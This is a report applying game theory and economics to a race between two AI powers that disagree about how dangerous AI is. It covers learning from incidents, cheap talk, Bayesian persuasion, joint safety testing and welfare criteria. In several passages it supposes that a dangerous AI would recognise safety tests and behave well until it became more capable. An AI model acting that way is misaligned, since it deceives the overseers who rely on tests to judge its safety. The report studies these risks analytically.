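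Companies can select for optimism without anyone planning it. Englmaier cites a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs in which 81% put their business's chance of survival above 70% and 33% were certain it would survive, although about 75% of new ventures fail within five years. People who doubt that a business will work are less likely to start one. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build are probably also less likely to start a company that builds it, much as the unilateralist's curse leaves a decision to whoever is most optimistic. This selection doesn't exclude everyone with doubts. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the frontier*, from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies.

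A government that leaves decisions about AI to such companies may therefore have a bold agent unintentionally. A company might also race because, like the labs in Gan's model, it has less to lose than the country does. Foreign rivals could respond to the company's behaviour as they would to that of a leader the government had chosen in order to frighten them. They would also ask how quickly the government could pass a law to stop the company.

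Biases can also last because they benefit the people who hold them, even if no one chose them for that reason. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) studies players with distorted beliefs about what their opponents will do. A pair of distortions can be stable if each is the best response to the other, so neither player would gain by holding more accurate beliefs. If bold companies or leaders tend to beat cautious rivals, they may become more common even if every board and voter picked them for unrelated reasons.

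## Learning about the danger while racing

So far, A and B have changed their estimates of the danger only when they exchanged them. But a real race takes years, and both sides can learn from whether AI systems cause accidents in that time, though they won't necessarily draw the same conclusions.

### Experiments that a rival can watch

Economists study this kind of learning with a "two-armed bandit", an imaginary slot machine with two levers. The safe lever has known results. A player can find out whether the risky lever is better or worse only by trying it. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) models several players who have the same machine and learn from each other's experiments.

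A player in this position would rather free-ride, letting someone else take the risk and learning from the result. The opposing encouragement effect may lead a player to experiment more, because good results would persuade the others to experiment too, and it could then learn from their results.

In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) studied a lever that may pay out after a random delay. Free-riding leads to too little experimentation in every equilibrium where players' choices depend only on their current beliefs. There is no encouragement effect, because one success proves that the lever is good and players then have nothing left to learn from each other. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) warns that such conclusions may depend crucially on which kind of equilibrium researchers assume.

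*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) is the version closest to AI. In it, players learn about the danger from damaging failures. The paper gives the example of Airbus, which went back to an older type of battery for its A350 after several incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787. In the simplest form of the model, only a bad machine can fail, and it does so at random. A single failure therefore proves the machine bad, and everyone returns permanently to the safe alternative.

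Users refuse to try a machine if it is too likely to be bad. The table shows this threshold, calculated from the formulas and one set of numbers in *Breakdowns*.

| Who is deciding | Highest probability at which they try it |
|---|---|
| One user who considers only current costs | 25% |
| One user who also values learning | 40% |
| Two users acting separately | 46% |
| Two users acting together | 50% |

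The encouragement effect raises the limit from 40% to 46%, and free-riding keeps it below 50%. Free-riding also makes two separate users commit only part of their resources when the probability is between 33% and 46%. In that range, each user would turn down free evidence that slightly shifted their shared estimate, because of how it would change the other user's behaviour.

Keller and Rady's users start with the same estimate. Suppose instead that A thinks the machine is 50% likely to be bad and B thinks 10% (this report's own calculation). B tries it at once, while A watches and joins in when its own estimate has fallen to 33%. This takes about 0.7 times as long as a bad machine lasts on average. So when the users disagree, the more fearful one free-rides on the less fearful one's early testing.

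This arrangement suits A because B alone bears the losses from its failures. But an AI catastrophe would ruin A as well, so A might prefer to stop B's experiment.

### What a quiet period tells each side

If a dangerous technology causes incidents at a rate of λ a year and a safe one causes none, a period without incidents lowers the probability p that the technology is dangerous at the rate

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)

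This is Bayes' rule applied continuously. It is easier to use in terms of odds, which are p / (1 − p):

odds after t quiet years = starting odds × e^(−λt)

Suppose λ is 0.5, and A puts the probability of danger at 50% and B at 10%. (The calculations in this part and the next are this report's own.) Two quiet years multiply both sides' odds by 0.37, so A's estimate falls to 27% and B's to 4%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 23, but A's odds are still nine times B's, and the ratio of A's probability to B's rises from five to nearly seven. A reaches B's starting estimate of 10% after 4.4 quiet years, when B's estimate is about 1%.

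In *Breakdowns*, two users learn twice as fast as one because either machine could fail, but only if each user sees the other's failures. If A thinks B would hide half its incidents, two years with no reported incidents at B's laboratories lower A's estimate of the danger only to 38%.

If safe technology never causes incidents, one incident raises both sides' estimates of the danger to 100% and ends their disagreement. Real incidents are usually more ambiguous. Suppose safe technology also causes incidents, at a rate of 0.1 a year. An incident then multiplies each side's odds that the technology is dangerous by five, the ratio of the dangerous technology's incident rate to the safe technology's. A's estimate rises from 50% to 83% and B's from 10% to 36%. One incident offsets the effect of about four years without one.

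These changes can affect who wants to race. Suppose the technology is either dangerous, with a 40% chance of catastrophe if one side races, or safe, with no chance of one. At the start, A estimates its own risk at 20% and would keep to a mutual pause, while B estimates its own risk at 4% and would race. After about three years without an incident, A's estimate falls below the usual threshold of 9.1%, and A wants to race too.

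An incident at the start would have the opposite effect. B's own estimate of the risk would rise to 14%, and both sides would prefer a mutual pause. But if the first incident came after more than about 1.6 quiet years, B would already be too confident of its safety for one incident to change its mind. An early accident could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than an equally serious one later.

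### When the rivals interpret silence differently

All this assumes that A and B agree about what a dangerous technology would do in its early years, but they may not. B may think a dangerous AI would already be causing trouble, so it grows more optimistic with each year that passes without any. A may expect the danger to appear only when AI becomes much more capable, in which case A learns nothing from a quiet year with today's systems. This resembles the earlier disagreement over whether a dangerous system would recognise a safety test and behave well.

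With incident rates still at 0.5 and 0.1, two years without an incident lower B's estimate from 10% to 5% and leave A's at 50%. The ratio of A's odds to B's rises from 9 to 20. Their estimates have moved further apart even though both sides saw the same events and interpreted them correctly given what each expected.

This can happen even if A is not certain of its view. Suppose A thinks that a dangerous AI has a 70% chance of looking like a safe one until it becomes more capable. Two quiet years lower A's estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous from 50% to 45%. They also make A more confident that any danger is hidden, so each further quiet year has less effect. A's estimate stays above 41% until AI reaches the capability that worries A, however long the quiet lasts.

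Even though A believes the danger is hidden, one incident still raises its estimate from 50% to 69%. B's estimate rises from 10% to 36%, a larger change in odds, because B expected a dangerous AI to cause incidents early. Incidents therefore narrow the disagreement between these two rivals, which quiet periods widen. After this incident, A's odds are only four times B's, down from nine times.

That convergence depends on B accepting that an incident is evidence about AI in general. If B treats it as a fault that its engineers have since fixed, B's estimate may hardly change. A and B would then disagree about how to interpret both accidents and the absence of accidents.

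### How fast to adopt a technology while learning about it

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use the same updating rule to ask how quickly a society should adopt a technology like AI. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, meaning the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, and some sectors that have already switched then can't switch back.

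If every sector switched to AI at once, a disaster would leave many of them unable to switch back. It is better to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and extend adoption as years without a disaster make one seem less likely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average if it is coming. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if AI raises it to 3.8%.

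A better technology should spread more slowly, partly because the possible damage grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses when the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, and faster growth then justifies faster adoption.

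Two societies with A's and B's estimates would follow very different schedules. With the 2.6% growth rate and an initial chance of disaster of 10%, adoption should begin after about 12 years and finish after about 32. With an initial chance of 50%, it should begin after about 32 years and finish after about 64 (this report's calculation from their formula). The more fearful society would therefore start at about the time the other finished, even though both followed the same updating rule.

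In this model, society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many possible misuses before adoption is widespread, and leave learning through experiments to future work. The assumption matters a great deal for a pause, because in *Breakdowns* nobody learns while everyone uses the safe machine, so a mutual pause would leave A at 50% and B at 10% for as long as it lasted. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which discusses a paper by Gans (2024), argues that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause. Without such learning, it argues, the only option is to push forward unless people are really worried. A is really worried and B isn't, so they would also disagree about a pause that taught them nothing.

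### When waiting can lose the race

A society with no rival can wait and still have the technology later, but a racer that waits may lose it for good. Suppose a side could win by deploying its AI today, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is dangerous, in which case deploying it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the usual payoffs (again this report's own working), deploying today has an expected payoff of 4.5. If the side could first spend a year finding out whether the AI is dangerous, with no risk of a rival deploying in the meantime, its expected payoff would be 9. If a rival might deploy first, with the same risk of catastrophe, waiting is better only if the chance of this is below 19%.

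Information is also worth less when it helps a rival. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (2019) studies two players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They choose between a lever with a known chance of success and one whose chance is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A very patient player with no rival would try the unknown lever for almost any known chance of success, because finding a better lever would outweigh any number of failed trials. But two rivals never try it if the known lever succeeds more than about 59% of the time.

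The larger difference is that the most informative AI failure may be the last one. After a battery fire, manufacturers can go back to the old battery, but nobody could use the lesson of an AI catastrophe. If a dangerous AI gave no smaller warnings, a side that raced would grow steadily more confident until it either won or caused the catastrophe. Racing would then have no value as an experiment, because no result that the side survived would make it stop.

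*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) combines waiting and racing in one model. Two states gain technical knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states and ends the game. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

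The state that is behind waits to catch up if it doesn't much mind losing or its technology is too weak to win. If it strongly wants to avoid losing and has a reasonable chance of winning, it cuts corners. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the state can get the same performance from a version of its technology that it understands better.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, states learn how to make the technology safe, and they always agree about how dangerous each version is. In this report's own example, the states disagree about the danger, and the leader is about to win safely. The laggard has one chance to deploy first, and its attempt has a 50% chance of failing harmlessly. With the usual payoffs, the laggard takes the gamble if it puts the risk of disaster below 9.1%. State A, which puts the risk at 20%, would therefore wait if it were behind, while state B, which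 puts it at 5%, would try to deploy.

So it can be safer for the more fearful side to be behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, A's fear delays the danger only if A is ahead, because the side that is behind adds no danger until it catches up. Which model fits better depends on whether a country that is behind in AI could still add much to the danger.

Safety research can also backfire in Stafford and colleagues' model. In one example, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, but are willing to hold back if the risk is above about 20%. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although much larger cuts would make one less likely. A quiet period could lower B's estimate of the risk below the same threshold without the technology having become any safer.

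### Whether a smaller disaster would stop a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", is unlikely to change the race much by itself, despite the common hope that it would frighten everyone into cooperating before a catastrophe happens. For example, an AI system might cut power to hospitals while balancing the load on an electricity grid. States might then conclude that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but its harm cancels out when each compares leading with following. Tan thinks a warning shot would work only if it led to new rules, such as making developers liable for unsafe deployment or making the winner share the prize.

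But an accident is also evidence about how likely AI is to stay under control, and that probability doesn't cancel out. Suppose a dangerous AI has a 20% chance of staying under control and a safe one always does (again this report's own working). When an incident raises B's estimate that AI is dangerous from 10% to 36%, its estimated chance of control falls from 92% to 71%. If the winner takes everything, B now prefers leading to following only if AI is worth more than 1.4 times the investment, up from 1.09 times. This small change doesn't affect B's choice if AI is worth 20 times the investment. So Tan is right about a state that is certain its rival will deploy.

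The incident matters much more if B thinks A might hold back. With a catastrophe costing 100 times the investment, the incident raises B's survival threshold from about 10 times the investment to 41 times. If AI is worth 20 times the investment, then before the incident B would have deployed regardless of what A did, but afterwards it would wait if A waited. The incident has made an agreement to stop possible, though it hasn't stopped the race. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an incident could make pacing possible by raising both firms' estimates of the hazard.

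Tan also warns that a warning shot would speed up the race if a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, because a worse catastrophe increases the saviour premium. The effect may depend on whose AI caused the accident. In the earlier example, a state gave its own AI an 80% chance of staying under control and its rival's 70%, and was willing to deploy first once AI was worth 6.25. If an accident at the rival's laboratory lowers the state's estimate for the rival's AI to 60%, that threshold falls to 0 and the state rushes. If an accident at its own laboratory lowers the estimate for its own AI to 70%, the threshold rises to 14.3. If each state thinks its own AI is safer, a single accident could make the state where it happened slow down and its rival speed up.

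Warnings have more effect in the other models, partly because of what those models leave out. In *Breakdowns*, everyone stops immediately after one conclusive failure, but there is no prize for being first. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society responds to a disaster by abandoning the new technology wherever the damage exceeds the benefit and abandoning it is still possible. In their main example, though, half the sectors already using the technology cannot abandon it.

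A warning may also remove only one of the racers. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) describe how Didier Queloz, who began a doctorate in 1992, had to decide whether to search for planets around other stars. A decade of failure had made success look less likely, but it had also driven away many competitors. Queloz joined the search and helped find a planet. An accident could give B a similar opportunity. Suppose the two sides are in a game of chicken, and the accident frightens A into staying out whatever B does. If B's estimate of its own risk rises only from 5% to 8%, B still prefers to race alone, and it now has no competitor.

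## Trying to raise a rival's estimate of the danger

An accident may raise B's estimate of the danger, but A can't count on one. A can instead try to persuade B by giving warnings, sharing test results, or slowing down where B can see it.

Unless a source is named, the calculations below are this report's own, and most use one example. AI is either safe or dangerous, and dangerous AI has a 36% chance of causing a catastrophe, whether one side races or both do. A puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 50%, and B puts it at 10%. With the usual payoffs, B would keep to a mutual pause if its estimate reached 25%. At 10% it races whatever A does, so A races too. A expects a payoff of −18 from this race, and B expects −3.6.

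### Why B can ignore a warning

Suppose A announces that its secret research has proved AI dangerous. If B believed this, it would be willing to pause. A wants B to be willing to pause if the research found danger. But A also wants this if the research found that AI is safe, because A could then race alone while B paused, for a payoff of 10 instead of the 0 it would get from an even race. A would make the same announcement in both cases, so B learns nothing from it.

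Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that nobody can check and that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff. In slides for an MIT course, *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) notes that such messages convey nothing in equilibrium if the receiver has two choices and the sender always wants the receiver to make the same one.

Talk can convey more when the choice is a matter of degree. In Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an informed sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges are narrower when the two sides' interests are closer. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100%. B wants its level of caution to match the danger, while A wants B to be 10 points more cautious than that. If each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred level, A can credibly say only whether the danger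 is above or below 30%. B then sets its caution at 65% or 15%. The cutoff is 30% because A would then want a caution of 40%, which is halfway between B's two responses, so A would be indifferent between the two messages. A could distinguish five ranges if it wanted only 2 extra points of caution, but could convey nothing if it wanted 25 or more.

B may believe A about where the danger lies, even if it ignores A's claims about whether there is any danger. Suppose one of B's two laboratories is dangerous and only A knows which. B will close a laboratory only if it is at least 75% sure that laboratory is the dangerous one. If A gains equally from either closure, it has no reason to lie. But if A gains 1 when the small laboratory closes and 2 when the large one does, it is tempted to name the large one every time. B would then learn nothing from A's claim and close neither.

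A can do better by being a little less self-serving. It names the large laboratory whenever that one is dangerous, and one time in three when it isn't. When A names the large laboratory, B is then exactly 75% sure that it is dangerous. If B closes it half the time, A expects a gain of 1 whichever laboratory it names. These numbers come from an example in Wolitzky's lecture. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, describe this as gaining credibility by degrading self-serving information. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because even slight private reasons to prefer one outcome would probably determine what a sender says.

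### Choosing a test before seeing the result

A has more influence if it can commit to a test, and to reporting the result, before it knows the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both think a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. If the prosecutor instead designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, the judge convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows how the investigation works.

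A can do the same to B. Suppose a test always raises an alarm if AI is dangerous, and raises a false alarm one time in three if it is safe. B expects an alarm with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4

and after an alarm its estimate of the danger is 0.1/0.4, or 25%, which is just enough to make it pause. So by B's own reckoning, the test makes it pause 40% of the time, although B thinks AI is only 10% likely to be dangerous.

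The test moves B's estimate to 25% with probability 0.4 and to 0% with probability 0.6, so the average stays at 10%. Bayes' rule requires any test to preserve this average, but it places no other limit on how the estimates are spread. A loses nothing when no alarm sounds, because B was already racing and simply continues. The highest probability of a pause that A can achieve, as B calculates it, is B's initial estimate divided by its threshold. A test with more false alarms would never make B pause. If half of safe systems set it off, for example, an alarm would raise B's estimate only to 18%, and B would keep racing.

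### Why A expects the test to work

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start with the same estimate. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (2016) drops this assumption. The two sides openly disagree about the danger but agree on how likely each result would be if AI were dangerous and if it were safe.

A thinks AI is 50% likely to be dangerous, so it expects the same test to raise an alarm 67% of the time. The table compares this test with two more accurate ones, which also always detect danger.

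| False alarms if AI is safe | B's estimate after an alarm | Chance of an alarm, according to B | Chance of an alarm, according to A | A's forecast of B's average estimate after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 25% | 40% | 67% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 19% | 55% | 29% |
| None | 100% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

B thinks removing the false alarms cuts the chance of a pause by three quarters, but A thinks the chance falls only from 67% to 50%, because A expects most of the alarms to be genuine.

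A may not want the false alarms. If AI is safe and both sides are equally likely to win, a race is worth 0 to each, the same as a mutual pause. So if both sides pause after an alarm, each of the three tests is worth 18 to A and 3.6 to B, because each prevents the race they would otherwise run when AI is dangerous. Shared testing is therefore worth five times as much to A as to B. A would benefit from a false alarm only if it expected to lose a safe race.

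*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves the result illustrated in the last column. When two people disagree, each expects a more informative test to bring the other's estimate closer to their own, on average. B expects a perfect test to lower A's estimate to 10%, and A expects it to raise B's to 50%. They could therefore agree to the same test, each expecting the result to support their own view.

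In an experiment reported in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026), participants expected evidence to move others towards their own view, but expected better evidence to move others only slightly further. A government that thinks this way would undervalue an accurate test.

A can also choose what to test. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project that may be worth 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat works harder the more valuable the project seems, and expects 1.7, while the politician openly disagrees and expects only 1.1. Revealing the true value would probably discourage the bureaucrat. But the politician thinks 1.5 is unlikely, and the bureaucrat thinks it quite likely. A test that shows only whether the value is 1.5 would therefore, by the politician's estimate, raise the bureaucrat's average expectation to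 1.8. Similarly, A might do better with a narrow test of one kind of failure than with a general inquiry into whether AI is dangerous.

### Gathering evidence, and hiding it

If A expects evidence to prove it right, it has a reason to pay for research. Che and Kartik study this motive in an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion. The adviser can work harder to find evidence, and can hide it but not fake it. An adviser who agrees about the facts but wants a different decision has less reason to look, because they can't expect the evidence to favour their side on average. So a rival that really fears AI should be keener on honest research than one that only wants to slow its competitor down.

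The disagreement also gives the adviser a reason to hide results that support the decision-maker's view, so the decision-maker becomes suspicious when the adviser reports nothing. Suppose A runs a perfectly accurate study that has an 80% chance of producing a result, and publishes the result only if it is alarming. If A publishes nothing, B's estimate falls from 10% to about 2%, because B knows that A may be hiding a reassuring result. Che and Kartik find that this suspicion gives the adviser a second reason to put effort into finding evidence, since only hard evidence can dispel it. A research programme that reports nothing can therefore leave B less afraid than if A had never started it.

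### What would make a test believable

Kamenica and Gentzkow list several ways people already commit to reporting what they find. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals will consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, and departing from the registered design invalidates the study. In other cases the audience watches the test, as when a soft drink company holds a public tasting.

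Two AI powers could borrow from all of these. They could publish a protocol that names the systems they will test, the number of runs and what counts as an alarm. Engineers from both sides could run the tests together, or inspectors trusted by both could run them and announce the results. A wouldn't have to promise to publish everything, but B would need to know that a test took place and how it worked, and be able to verify whatever A reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that under these conditions the outcome is the same even if the sender can withhold results, because the receiver interprets silence as a result the sender didn't like.

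B may still suspect that A has rigged the test to raise an alarm whatever the truth. If the honest test never gives false alarms, B pauses after an alarm as long as it thinks the chance of rigging is no more than one in three. If the honest test gives false alarms 10% of the time, B pauses only if it thinks the chance of rigging is no more than 26%. If the honest test gives false alarms one time in three, an alarm from it only just brings B to its threshold for pausing, so any suspicion of rigging keeps B racing.

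A also has to guess B's starting estimate. Kosterina models a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior and prepares for the worst case. If B started at 8% instead of 10%, the test designed for 10% would never make B pause. If the test gave false alarms no more than 15% of the time, an alarm would make B pause as long as B started at 5% or above, and A would still expect an alarm about 58% of the time. The test that would be best if B started at exactly 10% is therefore a poor choice when A is unsure of B's estimate, and A gives up little by choosing a more accurate one.

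All this assumes that A trusts a reassuring result. Suppose A thinks that a dangerous AI has a 70% chance of recognising the test and behaving well. Even if the test never gives a false alarm, A then expects it to raise an alarm only 15% of the time. If there is no alarm, B concludes that AI is safe, while A still puts the danger at 41%. The test can do A little harm while B is racing anyway. But if B has already paused, a reassuring result could lead B to resume racing, so A might press for testing before an agreement and oppose it afterwards.

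### Slowing down as a signal

A could also slow its own programme to show that it means what it says. In Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), a state that wants to cooperate can prove it by making a sacrifice, provided it is more willing to take risks for mutual cooperation than a state that plans to cheat. The sacrifice reveals the state's intentions. If A and B have different priors, B learns from a slowdown that A thinks the danger is high, but has no reason to raise its own estimate. When B puts the danger at 10%, A's slowdown only helps B win.

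A slowdown is more useful once B is worried enough to pause but doesn't trust A. Suppose B now puts the danger at 30% and would pause if it were at least 82% sure that A would too. A might be calm, with an estimate of 10%, and might be hoping to race alone once B has stopped. A calm A would gain 9.6 from this trick, while a frightened A would gain 18 from a real pause. Only a frightened A would accept a slowdown that lowers its payoff by between 9.6 and 18, so B can use such a slowdown to tell a frightened A from a calm one. A frightened A still takes a risk, because B may not respond. If the slowdown lowers A's payoff by 10, it is worthwhile only if B is at least 55% likely to pause in return.

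In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the predicted direction of the signals' effects. They describe the difficulty of finding a signal that demands enough sacrifice to be believable but not so much that a state dare not send it.

*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that a leader's stated intention to cooperate can be credible if businesses make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. By this argument, a government's announcement of an AI slowdown would no longer be cheap talk if its AI companies cancelled their chip orders in response.

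Paying for an accurate joint test is also a costly signal, and it can change B's view of both A and the danger. The test is worth 18 to a frightened A but only 3.6 to an A that shares B's original estimate of 10%. If the test cost A 10 to arrange, only a frightened A would offer it.

### Waiting to be proved right

A's confidence that evidence will convince B can also delay an agreement. Suppose B would pause today for a payment of 6, which is what it expects to gain by breaking the pause and racing alone. A conclusive study is due in a year, and nobody can win the race before then. B will pause without payment if the study finds danger, and A will have no reason to pay if it finds that AI is safe. So A prefers to wait unless it thinks the year of racing carries more than a 6% risk of catastrophe.

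Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, finds this kind of delay in a model where two people bargain over a prize. At each date, chance determines who makes an offer. Each expects to get more turns than the other thinks likely, and both learn from who has had turns so far. Each therefore waits, expecting the other to learn from events and accept worse terms. They wait even though both know from the start when they will settle and both lose from the delay.

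The two sides settle when they stop learning quickly, long before they agree about their chances. Suppose their estimates of their own chances add up to 125% at the start, and each date of delay shrinks the prize by 1%. Yildiz's conditions imply that they settle by date 5 at the latest, when the estimates still add up to about 111%. The excess over 100% wouldn't be negligible by Yildiz's standard until date 95. If neither side expected to learn much, they would settle at once, however optimistic they were. A might therefore reach a deal sooner with a stubborn B than with an open-minded one, because A would have no hope of changing a stubborn B's mind.

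*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2011), a later review, adds that optimistic bargainers who face a deadline wait until just before it to agree. In an AI race, the deadline might be the point when one side can win or when catastrophe becomes possible, and nobody knows when that will be.

### When B would rather not be tested

A joint test may also reveal how a side's best systems work. Suppose this leak cuts the tested side's chance of winning a safe race from 50% to 30%, making that race worth −4 to it. A thinks there is only an even chance that AI is safe and the race goes ahead, so it expects to lose 2 from a leak of its secrets, far less than the 18 it gains from an accurate test. B thinks the race is 90% likely to go ahead, so it expects to lose 3.6 from a leak of its own secrets, which cancels its entire gain from the test. Starting with A's systems would therefore be easier, if both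 sides accept that these are similar enough to B's for the result to apply to both.

B has a stronger reason to refuse a joint test if A's fear is keeping A out of the race. Suppose that dangerous AI has a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe if both sides race, and 36% if only one does. A now stays out and B races alone, which B expects to be worth 6. An accurate joint test would end this advantage, because B would stop too if the test found danger, and A would join the race if it found none. B's expected payoff would fall from 6 to 0.

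B might still want to know the truth, as long as A didn't find out. If B could run the same test in secret, it would race alone after a reassuring result and pause after an alarming one, and its expected payoff would be 9. So B may be testing in secret even if it refuses joint testing.

A could offer to pay B to take part in a joint test. A's payoff is −26 if it stays out while B races, and an accurate test would raise that to 0, so A could pay B much more than the 6 that B would give up. But if B expects such an offer, it has a reason to refuse testing until A makes one.

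## Judging whether a race is wasteful when beliefs differ

Few economists would object to a payment or a joint test from which A and B both expect to gain. They call a change a Pareto improvement if at least one party gains and nobody loses, and an outcome Pareto efficient if no such change is possible. By this standard, a race is wasteful if both sides would rather pause. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that this is true of AI, because all states prefer coordinated restraint to a race "with uncertain winners and certain risks". But a state's preferences depend on its beliefs. When those beliefs differ, both sides may prefer to race even though no single set of beliefs would make the race worthwhile for both.

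### A race that both sides want

Suppose each side puts the joint risk at 5% and gives itself an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. (Unless a source is named, the calculations below are this report's own.) With the usual payoffs, each side values the race at

0.95 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) − 0.05 × 100 = 0.7

Suppose a race is worth 10 to the winner and −10 to the loser, with a 5% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100. A mutual pause is worth 0 to each. If each side gives itself an 80% chance of winning, both expect to gain from racing, so the race counts as a Pareto improvement on the pause. But they can't both be right about their chances. Under any shared belief about who will win, the race is worth −10 to the two together, because the winner's gain and the loser's loss cancel and the risk of catastrophe lowers each side's expected payoff by 5.

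Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, meaning that people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In one example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the rest because they expect it to preserve it. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside observer no reason to support or oppose the bridge. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides who agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

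The closest parallel to the AI race is the duel in Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). Two men each value winning at 1, not duelling at 0 and dying at −5. Both want to fight because each thinks he is at least 85% likely to win. The paper argues only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

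### Two ways to rule out bets

Economists have proposed stricter standards for cases like these. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) adds a condition to the usual requirement that everyone affected prefer the change given their own beliefs. There must also be at least one belief that, if they all held it, would make them all prefer the change.

A bet on the price of oil fails this test because no shared probability lets both bettors expect to win. A start-up deal can pass even if the founder thinks the company is 90% likely to succeed and the investor puts the chance at 30%. Suppose the investor covers the cost in return for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if the investor shared the founder's belief, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

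The AI race above fails the no-betting criterion for the same reason as the oil bet. Its total value is never positive, so no shared belief could make both sides expect to gain. The pause fails too, because both sides prefer to race. The criterion therefore ranks neither the race nor the pause above the other.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow contains natural down. Each is 90% sure he is right, and the loser will pay the winner $100. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner will pay $50 to replace it. Each expects a profit of $35, but together they are certain to lose $50.

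The belief-neutral criterion judges an outcome under every reasonable belief, meaning every weighted average of the participants' beliefs. One version adds up everyone's payoffs. The AI race totals −10 under all of these beliefs, so it is worse than the pause. That conclusion depends on giving the two sides similar weight. Under A's beliefs, the race is worth 0.7 to A and −10.7 to B, so a planner who gave A's payoff more than about 15 times the weight of B's would favour racing under A's beliefs, though not under B's.

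The other version doesn't require choosing weights. An outcome is inefficient if, under each reasonable belief, some alternative would be better for both sides, possibly with a payment between them. Under A's beliefs, both sides would be better off replacing the race with a pause in which B pays A 5, and under B's beliefs the same is true of a pause in which A pays B 5. The race is therefore inefficient, but the two governments wouldn't agree to replace it with a pause, because each would want to be paid at least 0.7 to give it up.

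A planner who followed this criterion would have to overrule both sides. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this is paternalistic and intend the criterion for cases where the planner knows some beliefs are distorted. Cres and Tvede, in *Regulation based on differences in beliefs*, set out three conditions for such regulation and show that only laissez-faire satisfies them all. Their work concerns financial trading, where people can refuse a trade they dislike. The case for laissez-faire is much weaker when B races against A's wishes, because A can't refuse its share of the risk.

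### Where the criteria disagree or give no answer

The table applies both criteria to four races. In the first two, the winner gains 10 from controlled AI and the loser loses 10, so its combined value to the two sides is zero. In the last two, the winner gains 20 and the loser gets 0. In all four, each side loses 100 if there is a catastrophe.

| Race | Expected payoff from racing (A, B) | Total under reasonable beliefs | Better by the no-betting criterion | Better by the belief-neutral criterion |
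|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total value 0, each 80% sure of winning, both put risk at 5% | 0.7, 0.7 | −10 | Unranked | Pause |
| Total value 0, even odds, A puts risk at 20% and B at 5% | −20, −5 | −40 to −10 | Pause | Pause |
| Total value 20, each 80% sure of winning, both put risk at 10% | 4.4, 4.4 | −2 | Race | Pause |
| Total value 20, even odds, A puts risk at 20% and B at 1% | −12, 8.9 | −24 to 17.8 | Unranked | Unranked |

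In the second race, the two sides disagree about the danger, but both criteria favour the pause. Whichever side is right, the race brings no overall benefit that could offset the risk.

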